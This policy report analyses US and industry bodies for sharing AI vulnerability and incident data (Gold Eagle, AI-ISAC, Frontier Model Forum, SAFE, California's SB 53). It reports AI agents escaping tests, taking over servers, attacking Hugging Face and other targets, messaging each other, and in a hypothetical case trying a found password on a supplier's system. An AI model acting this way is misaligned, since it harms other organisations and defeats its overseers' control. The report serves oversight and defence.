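Andersen's main worry in February was duplication. According to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, the government did not want to create something too similar to what companies already had or parallel to industry's efforts. Sector ISACs already warn their members about phishing and malware. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already connects some of the leading developers. Gold Eagle now handles software vulnerabilities that AI finds. Security teams that receive the same warning from several sources waste time on the duplicates and may start to ignore all the warnings.

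Gekker and colleagues reply that the existing channels do not consistently collect AI-specific incidents or pass them to everyone who needs them, and that the Forum has gaps in participation and in the depth of its security work. They also want a new centre to extend the technical formats security teams already use rather than invent its own. Hersman argues separately for the fusion centre, which would handle classified threats while ISACs dealt with AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities.

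The objection that the AI-ISAC would duplicate existing ISACs is strong for only some of its likely work. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that the centre would help the government warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. A bank's existing ISAC can handle the phishing and most of the malware, even if a model wrote them. It is much less likely to have people who can tell whether a model's training data has been poisoned, or why an agent left its test environment. A small AI-ISAC that did only this specialised work and sent its warnings through the existing ISACs would avoid most of the duplication.

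A more serious problem is that companies may not report their worst incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other developers disclosed, often weeks or months late, further cases in which agents had broken out. CNA reported that some came to light only because independent researchers had found them first. The Next Web, cited by Infobae, doubted that the industry would volunteer bad news. Gekker and colleagues would tie membership benefits to reporting, but that works only if the centre learns when a member has failed to report an incident. Outside auditors like those the accord describes could help by checking each year that a company had reported every incident in its own records.

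Legal protection would make honest reporting easier. *AI Integrity* recommends a safe harbour that includes a DHS rule not to treat attacks such as data poisoning as competitively sensitive business information. DHS could write such a rule for its own centre, but the AI-ISAC would still need Congress to renew the 2015 Act to have an antitrust exemption and, for some kinds of poisoning, to widen the Act's definitions.

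Officials do not appear to have explained who would pay for the AI-ISAC. The companies on *AI Integrity*'s list could easily share the cost of a small team of analysts, and membership fees would protect the centre from a federal cut like the one to MS-ISAC. But if a few developers paid for everything, they could threaten to leave whenever the centre proposed to warn the public about one of their models. Combining fees with multi-year federal money would make the centre harder for either the developers or the government to control.

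## Gold Eagle: a US government clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software flaws, especially the many that AI models now find. Its staff check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and help the software's maintainers fix them. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents.

Gold Eagle does not monitor networks. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says that a company under attack should still report it through existing channels. If Gold Eagle had opened a few weeks earlier, it could have handled the flaw in the software server that OpenAI's agents took over, but it would have had no obvious place for a report that the agents were leaving each other messages.

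### Who runs it and who may take part

It is unusual for the Treasury to host a software security programme. According to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), banks had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced AI models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that move money between banks. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Bessent then helped shape Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

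The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, and the launch came 12 days after that deadline. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse's jobs are to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans for flaws, to find and validate flaws, and to coordinate and prioritise repairs.

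When Gold Eagle launched, the administration did not specify which agency would oversee daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, Wiley Rein described the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. CISA owns the system that handles disclosure, and an institute at Carnegie Mellon University operates it. A company whose report leaked might struggle to establish which of these four organisations was responsible.

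Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, but much less is public about who handles the reports. A senior official told reporters that "a team of industry and government engineers" would triage, prioritise and fix flaws, but the White House declined to name the companies involved, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them. The choice of companies matters because an engineer on the team may learn of a flaw in a competitor's product weeks before the public does.

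Participation is voluntary, and no public document mentions a fee. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authorities and resources. This let the programme start quickly, but a programme without its own budget is easy to shrink.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of companies use to unpack compressed files. The flaw lets anyone who sends the program a specially built file take over the machine running it. Two volunteers maintain the program in their spare time.

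| Step | Known arrangement | Rule not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Gold Eagle coordinates scans so that organisations do not repeat each other's work | How a company registers a scan, and who can see the register |
| Submission | Reports made with AI go to Gold Eagle; traditional reports still go to VINCE, CISA's existing system | The terms for companies that want a larger role than reporting |
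| Validation | Gold Eagle removes duplicates, and engineers check that the flaw is real | Which companies' engineers see the details |
| Ranking | The most urgent flaws go first | The criteria |
| Notice to the maintainer | A report that qualifies opens a case in VINCE, under CISA's established disclosure standards | Whether the maintainer can object to others seeing the case |
| Patch | The maintainer fixes the program; Gold Eagle cannot order a fix | What help volunteers can expect |
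| Wider release | Agencies and companies get ranked advice, and VINCE publishes the flaw and the remedy | Who gets a warning before a patch exists |

Lawyers' accounts differ on where reports go first. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes reports as entering VINCE, then moving to Gold Eagle for triage. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes them as entering Gold Eagle first, after which VINCE opens a case for those that meet its requirements. The second account is closer to CISA's guidance, which Wiley Rein quotes.

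Removing duplicates saves the two volunteers from reading the same report thirty times, but the duplicates are useful evidence. If three developers' models find the same flaw independently in a month, a criminal's model can probably find it too, so the flaw should move up the ranking.

Duplicates also help to estimate how many flaws remain. If one developer finds *a* flaw reports in a program, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

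*a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

With 100 flaws on the first list, 80 on the second and 40 on both, the estimated total is 200. The two developers have found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain to be found. The method assumes that each developer searches independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI models probably tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A clearinghouse could still calculate this estimate, unlike a single developer, because it would have both lists.

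The hardest choice comes at the last step, when Gold Eagle must decide whether to warn hospitals and banks before the volunteers have finished the patch. With an early warning, they can switch off the unpacking program or block compressed files. But attackers who see an instruction to switch off one program will know where to look, and thousands of recipients cannot keep it secret. If Gold Eagle waits, the operators stay exposed without knowing it. The right choice depends largely on whether attackers are already using the flaw, which a clearinghouse that doesn't monitor networks has to learn from someone else.

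### What it has done since July

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. In August CISA opened the intake for AI-assisted reports, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference. That month Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

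The government does not appear to have published any results by early December, including counts of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches released. The number of reports would be a poor measure, because a developer with enough computing power can generate as many as it likes. Better measures would be the share of reports that identify real flaws, the time from report to patch, and the share of affected machines that have installed the patch a month later.

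Sean Cairncross, who helped launch Gold Eagle when he was National Cyber Director, has lost that job to Kirsten Davies, formerly head of cyber security at Unilever, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

### What banks were promised

Banks have more reason than most companies to ask who will see the data Gold Eagle collects. The Treasury spent 2023 and 2024 persuading them to accept free security scans from CISA, and more than 500 smaller financial firms enrolled, according to American Banker's *Treasury's big push to protect banks from cyber threats*. The scans covered only systems exposed to the public internet. According to the Treasury's brochure *2024 U.S. Government Programs and Services for Financial Sector Security and Resiliency* (2024), each firm would get its own report, and CISA would also produce a monthly summary from aggregated, anonymised data.

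A bank could reasonably take this to mean that its results would stay private, but the brochure did not mention regulators.

Executive Order 14409 is equally vague. Its clearinghouse clause covers scanning, validation and patches, but does not explicitly require agencies to share their findings with one another. The White House went further in its launch statement, promising information to defenders "across the Federal government and the private sector". "Defenders" presumably means security staff rather than bank examiners, but no public rule confirms this. It is also unclear whether results from the older scans will go into Gold Eagle.

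The risk depends on what information Gold Eagle holds. A report of a flaw in an unpacking program doesn't identify the banks that use it, but a scan result shows that a named bank still runs the flawed version. The order makes the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating both scans and reports, so it could end up holding both. Anyone who combined them would know which banks were vulnerable and how to break into them.

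An examiner could use the same list to decide which banks to penalise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury. The Treasury has published no rules for Gold Eagle like those that separate E-ISAC from NERC's enforcement staff.

Much's *The Trump AI Executive Order* calls the Treasury's leadership of the clearinghouse "smart architecture" because the Treasury is close to bank regulators, which makes financial firms the clearinghouse's main constituency. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that regulators may eventually treat participation in Gold Eagle, or at least attention to its warnings, as part of sound risk management.

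The second view seems more realistic. Suppose Gold Eagle sends a bank a warning on 1 March and the bank installs the patch on 22 March. An examiner who never sees the bank's reports can still ask why the bank took three weeks. Participation could therefore create a regulatory risk even if the Treasury kept every scan result secret.

Regulators sometimes put repairs ahead of inspections. In May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations to give banks time to fix weaknesses that new AI models had exposed, according to people familiar with the decision, cited in Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). But regulators can end such a pause at their own discretion, so a bank's lawyers would still want a written limit on how examiners may use Gold Eagle's data.

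### The legal protection available

The 2015 information-sharing Act expressly covers vulnerabilities, so its provisions, including its limits on regulators, fit software flaws better than they fit most AI incidents, though three gaps remain.

Immunity generally requires a company to report through the Homeland Security channel. CISA's intake may count as that channel, but an email to a bank's usual contact at the Treasury might not. Wiley Rein advises companies that are unsure whether the Act covers their participation to also look for protection in contract terms or other government policies.

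Another is that the Act's protections may be temporary, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned.

The order also gives companies little to rely on, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. For developers who give officials early access to a new model, it calls for confidentiality, protection against insiders and limits on use. The clearinghouse clause lists no such protections, although a collection of unpatched flaws is arguably just as sensitive.

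Limits on use matter particularly because of the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult when it set up the clearinghouse. The NSA protects government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws help it do so. Neither the order nor the launch statement rules out the NSA using a reported flaw before the maintainer has fixed it. Nobody has shown that the NSA has done this, but a foreign maintainer, or a US company with many foreign customers, would still want a written rule against it.

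The government has answered these concerns only in part. CISA has said that Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces companies' own handling of flaws. Bank regulators have promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromises its confidential supervisory information, which can include network diagrams and the results of staged attacks. But banks "will not be able to sue to enforce the document" containing that promise, Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, said in American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. The promise also concerns information that regulators collect as supervisors, so it probably does not extend to Gold Eagle.

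### Why the store is a target

A stolen list of unpatched flaws can do more harm than one company's stolen secrets, because an attacker can use it against everyone who uses the software. The attacker can also start immediately, because the engineers have already confirmed that each flaw can be exploited and ranked the flaws by how much damage they could do.

The size of the list depends on how quickly flaws arrive and how long they wait for a patch. If Gold Eagle confirms λ flaws a day and each waits *W* days on average, the store holds about

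*L* = λ × *W*

flaws at any time. At 40 a day and 50 days each, that is 2,000. (These figures are invented, since the government has published none.) If better models double the arrivals to 80 a day and the wait stays the same, the store grows to 4,000. The wait would probably not stay the same. If maintainers can fix only 50 a day, the backlog grows by 30 every day without limit, and a clearinghouse that is very good at finding flaws becomes steadily more dangerous to rob.

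Recent breaches make this a practical concern. In November the Treasury took some systems offline at FinCEN, its financial crimes bureau, after a cyber incident, according to Arghire (2026) in *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*. Cybernews reported that the department said hackers had reached a "limited subset" of its systems but did not identify them. It also reported intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence around the same time. No public report connects any of these incidents to Gold Eagle.

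*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that bank regulators told a House committee on 1 December that they were being "vigilant". Financial trade associations had complained well before then. SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses* pointed to earlier incidents at both the Treasury and the OCC and argued that centralising so much data creates a prime target.

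In *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), SIFMA, which represents securities firms, proposes that banks let regulators view the most sensitive data without handing over a copy. Regulators would view it through the bank's own software, by screen-sharing or on a visit.

Gold Eagle could use this approach for scan results by sending each bank a test for the flaw. The bank could run the test itself and keep the list of affected machines. Coordinating scans also requires little sensitive data, since a register only has to record who is examining which program. The approach would not work for the flaws themselves, because engineers can't validate a flaw they haven't seen and the maintainer needs the details to write a patch. The best protection for those details is to give few people access and keep the store small, by deleting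 the attack details once a patch is out and slowing the scans when maintainers fall behind.

### Weaknesses that no maintainer can patch

Anthropic and OpenAI have reported a different kind of flaw to the government, one in the mathematics of encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The statement does not mention Gold Eagle.

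The unpacking program has two maintainers who can patch its flaw, and once most users have installed the patch, publishing the details does little harm. The mathematical weaknesses cannot be patched, so the affected methods must be replaced everywhere with post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The two companies had expected their own migration to take several years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Many banks, hospitals and governments will presumably take longer, so details of the weaknesses would stay dangerous for much longer than those of an ordinary flaw.

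The companies have therefore restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A handful of findings known to a few researchers is much easier to guard than thousands of flaws recorded in a system that many agencies and companies use.

But the secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat to the public. Withholding the dates also prevents anyone from judging whether "promptly" meant two days or two months. The public had to interpret hints. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings unsettled markets for a week before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. A few independent cryptographers, sworn to secrecy, could have confirmed the severity without revealing the method.

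AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement suggests that they have not. They argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and the fact that two rival companies found weaknesses separately within months supports this. The statement leaves unclear whether the two sets of findings overlap. If they do, a third laboratory could probably find the same weaknesses. Restricting access would then protect the public only until that happened, and its benefit would depend on how many organisations replaced their encryption first.

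## Exchanges run by industry: the Frontier Model Forum and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

AI companies already run one exchange of safety information without a government custodian, and a larger group of companies has drafted a second. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, six developers have agreed to tell each other about flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports about AI agents that break into other organisations' systems or nearly do so. The draft came out on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. SAFE had apparently not opened by early December.

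### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). xAI is not a member, nor is any company based outside the United States.

The Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways of sharing safety information, but its members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. They spent about a year working out with their lawyers what it would cover and how to protect the companies legally, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime, the Forum arranged smaller exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

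The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information. The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions in the 2015 information-sharing Act.

| Kind of information | The Forum's examples | Would the 2015 Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead a model | Sometimes |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Mostly |
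| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks or act autonomously | Mostly not |

Capabilities are the most awkward of the three for companies to share. A developer that warns its competitors about what an unreleased model can do also shows them how far its research has got, and they might change their release plans in response. The Act's antitrust exemption probably doesn't cover such a warning, so the members have to rely on their own agreement, which cannot bind a prosecutor.

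The Forum has announced that shared information must stay within the member firms and must concern major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons or advanced cyber attacks. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it, whether a member may use a competitor's jailbreak to improve its own products, or whether a member may show the jailbreak to a government official.

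### What the Forum has achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

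This is encouraging, but the update gives no numbers and no example of a danger that sharing removed. A simple measure would be the fraction of jailbreaks in the common collection that still work on each member's model a month after they are shared. The Forum could publish one average for all six companies without revealing any jailbreaks.

Members also seem to share information about people who copy their models. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share methods of detecting Chinese distillation and information about accounts that broke their terms of service. Distillation costs all three companies money, so they all want to stop it. A developer whose agent has escaped from a test has much less to gain from telling its competitors.

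The agreement covers model autonomy, so the July attack was a good test of it. OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server, but there is no public evidence that it warned the other members before its announcement on 21 July. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). An earlier warning might have prompted Anthropic to check its tests sooner.

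The Forum may not regard such warnings as its job. Its slides, *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*, treat incident reporting as a separate activity in which companies report to an authority after the event. In a brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described voluntary briefings to government as informal exchanges about whatever both sides agree is useful. A near miss could easily go unreported by either route, because no authority requires a report and the company would rather not volunteer one.

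### Who would take part in SAFE

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. The alliance had roughly two dozen founding members and more than 120 members a week later, including banks, software companies and security firms. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE.

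Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum. The Forum's other four members had not joined the alliance by October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to it.

SAFE would bind only organisations that agree to join. The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". Developers would want to know whether observers can read confidential reports, because an agency that can read them could open an investigation without having any control over SAFE.

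Such a wide membership partly makes up for the missing developers, since an incident often leaves traces at more than one company. Hugging Face could have reported the July break-in to SAFE even though OpenAI is outside the alliance. A cloud provider may notice an escape before the developer does. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, gave the example of ROME, an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected the agent's escape, and the training team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They identified their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with their training records.

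Reports from victims and cloud providers would not include the agent's transcripts, however, and they would miss any escape that touched nobody else's systems.

### What members would have to report

A SAFE member would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without permission
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

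Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report regardless of intent, even if the target was believed to be simulated. This rule would cover most of the summer's cases, in which agents attacked real systems during tests. It wouldn't cover a model that deceives its testers without attacking anything, or a customer who asks for help with a biological weapon. The Forum's categories fit those cases better.

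According to *What the evidence list actually defines*, an article by the AI agent company TinyFish, the member would have to preserve nine kinds of evidence after an incident. These include the instructions given to the agent, the trace of its actions, its tool calls, its identity and permissions, the credentials it used, and any human approvals. A member that stores nothing by default would have none of this evidence to preserve. TinyFish argues that such a list also determines which incidents reach the exchange, because an event without the listed records may never be reported.

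Preserving credentials also creates a risk, because a file of working passwords would be worth stealing. Members should cancel the passwords first and keep only enough to identify which ones the agent used.

SAFE could receive a large amount of material. Uber's system for monitoring AI agents handles more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. If one session in 100,000 produced a reportable near miss, Uber alone would file at least two reports a day on average. SAFE would therefore need a narrow definition of a near miss, or a short reporting form for routine ones.

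### One near miss from start to finish

Suppose a furniture retailer that belongs to SAFE uses an AI agent to order timber. On Thursday 4 March 2027, while checking a delivery date, the agent finds a supplier's password in an old email and tries to log in to the supplier's stock system. The login fails because the supplier has changed the password, so the agent emails the supplier instead. The retailer's software flags the login attempt that afternoon.

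Nobody has lost any data, but the agent would have entered another company's system if the password had still worked. The table assumes that SAFE counts this as a near miss, and that all the deadlines apply to near misses and run from the day of discovery. The 72-hour rule comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the other rules are also in Axios' account.

| Deadline | Duty | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
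| As soon as possible | Tell affected organisations | Calls the supplier on 4 March |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | Nothing, since the agent exposed no data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | Files it by Wednesday 10 March |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | Publishes by 3 April, or gives a reason not to |
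| 90 days | Provide an update on remediation | Reports by 2 June that the agent now needs approval for any new login |

SAFE's analysts would then compare the retailer's report with others. Suppose four other members have reported agents that used passwords from old files, and those agents ran on models from three different developers. The common cause is probably the access companies give their agents, not a fault in one model. SAFE could publish a test in which any company can put a fake password in a mailbox and see whether its agent tries it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists reusable tests and detection rules among the things the exchange might publish.

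No software maker could fix this problem with a patch, so Gold Eagle would be of little use. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar point from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies never publish cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

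The public report is the step most likely to fail. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A lawyer worried that the supplier might sue could probably find a constraint that applies, and the retailer could then meet every deadline without telling the public anything.

The starting point for the deadlines also matters a great deal. If OpenAI had been a member in July and the four business days had run from its monitoring tool's first alert on 27 June, it would have had to report to SAFE by 2 July, nine days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the period had started when OpenAI discovered the server takeover on 5 July, the report would have been due on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If it had started on 20 July, when the two companies found the link, the report would have been due three days after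 OpenAI told the public. A deadline that runs from the first credible alert would be the most useful but would also produce more false alarms.

### Who would control the reports

TinyFish says SAFE's reports would go to the alliance itself, not to an independent custodian. The Linux Foundation has announced some principles for governing the exchange: representatives from across the AI industry and its users would oversee it, no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings, and the same procedures would apply to open and proprietary systems. But TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* says SAFE still lacks a governance structure, among other things.

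The principles address control by one company better than they address interests that many members share. The alliance promotes open AI systems, and several of the drafters sell security products. Nvidia, for example, offers OpenShell, software that restricts what an agent can see and do. If SAFE's analysts concluded from a series of incidents that every company should restrict its agents this way, the advice might be right, but Nvidia would benefit. Competitors could also learn about each other's failures from the reports. SAFE could reduce both problems by employing its own analysts, describing the protection needed without naming a product, and excluding members from decisions about their own products or incidents.

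No published account of the draft mentions a penalty for a member that fails to report. The Linux Foundation presents the exchange as a way to learn from incidents, not to enforce rules. Expulsion is an obvious possible sanction, but it would do a developer little harm unless its customers cared about membership. They might, since Capital One, Visa and BlackRock belong to the alliance. If they bought AI services only from suppliers that reported to SAFE, a developer would have a commercial reason to join and report.

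### The draft since August

The Open Secure AI Alliance invited comments on the draft through GitHub. In September its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. By early December the alliance had apparently not announced a revised draft, a launch date or a first report.

The alliance has kept growing. In October Mark Weatherford, who now heads Nvidia's cyber security policy, told an audience in Prague that the Linux Foundation was vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. GitLab, a software company, joined that month, but its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), does not mention SAFE. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations would accept the reporting duties.

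Google, OpenAI and Anthropic separately plan to create a body with a confusingly similar name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors and guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, according to a summary of the plan in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The companies originally wanted a partnership with the federal government, but the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry first.

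It is unclear whether SAFA would collect reports itself. If it did, the developers' reports might go to one body and their customers' reports to another. That split would have been unhelpful in July, when OpenAI had the transcripts and Hugging Face had the record of the intrusion. The two bodies would need to use the same incident format and agree in advance to match their reports.

### Should industry hold the data?

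Industry can write a proposal faster than the government, but there is less evidence that it can start a working exchange faster. This matters because speed is a common argument for leaving exchanges to industry. The alliance published SAFE's draft a week after it formed, but SAFE has not opened, and the Forum took 20 months to reach its agreement. The government had not announced a launch of the AI-ISAC more than 16 months after proposing it.

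A better argument for industry-run exchanges is their distance from regulators. A developer might tell a private body about a weakness that it would hesitate to describe to an official. In June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models over a weakness in their safeguards, and some utilities distrust E-ISAC because it sits inside their regulator. Public records laws also generally don't apply to data held by a private body.

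A court can still order a company to hand over its reports. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence that members preserve. A plaintiff could already demand any transcripts a company had kept, so the extra risk comes from keeping them longer and writing an account of the incident within four business days. Early accounts are often wrong, and a plaintiff could quote the mistakes for years. OpenAI's first announcement, for example, gave a misleading impression of how it had discovered the attack.

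Both Nvidia and the Linux Foundation compare SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than a million reports from pilots and others in US aviation. That system has three protections:

- Reports go to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots.
- NASA removes the reporter's identity before the report enters the database.
- The aviation regulator waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days.

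SAFE has only promised the second. No private exchange can provide the third, because only legislators and regulators can waive public penalties. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. But signing up for a draft requires no sacrifice, and the alliance has not yet asked anyone for an embarrassing report.

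Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures. Lawmakers might still accept a narrow form of immunity. The aviation waiver excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, so a similar waiver for AI could cover the retailer's failed login but not the attack on Hugging Face.

Justin Boitano of Nvidia also compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. This confuses two parts of aviation safety. The NASA system relies mainly on people's written accounts, while flight recorders mainly provide evidence for official accident investigators, who can take them without the airline's consent. SAFE would lack both the protection pilots get when they report to NASA and the investigators' powers.

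Flores raised the related objection that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything. An exchange that depends on volunteers has no comparable way to detect incidents that go unreported. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who wrote the CircleID article, replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is a fair defence of starting with a voluntary exchange, but a record that omits the worst cases could make AI agents look safer than they are.

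Restricting membership also limits what the Forum can detect. If each member has a 10% chance of spotting a campaign, as the earlier formula assumes, the Forum's six members together have a 47% chance. If only a tenth of SAFE's 120 potential members contributed, those 12 would have a 72% chance. This comparison overstates SAFE's advantage, because a member such as a furniture retailer cannot see attacks on model weights or dangerous abilities in unreleased models. The six Forum members can, but most organisations that use their models never learn what they share through the Forum.

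Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone else can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers but would not have the final say on publication. He also wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define incidents before a pilot begins, because the first members' categories will be hard to change later. The rule would suit SAFE well, since its tests and detection rules are useful only if other companies can run them. The Forum has a stronger reason for secrecy, because a working jailbreak or a description of how a model could help make a weapon is dangerous in itself. It could still publish how many flaws its members had shared and how many they had fixed.

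## Government offices that receive AI incident reports: California and the European Union

California and the European Union (EU) require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government office, whereas joining the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE is voluntary. The offices receive only what the law defines as an incident, and California's definition is so narrow that state officials did not think it covered the attack on Hugging Face.

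### Who must report in California, and what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

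Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

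A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

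If a spy copied a model's weights, the theft would therefore usually be reportable only if somebody was hurt. The legislature could have used the wider wording in the same law's whistleblower protections, which also covers thefts of weights that cause only property loss.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report incidents but would face no fine under the clause for failing to do so.

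A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, all of which could fit into one paragraph. The reporting rules do not require transcripts or logs, and they give the OES no power to demand them, so the office could learn that a model had escaped but be unable to find out why.

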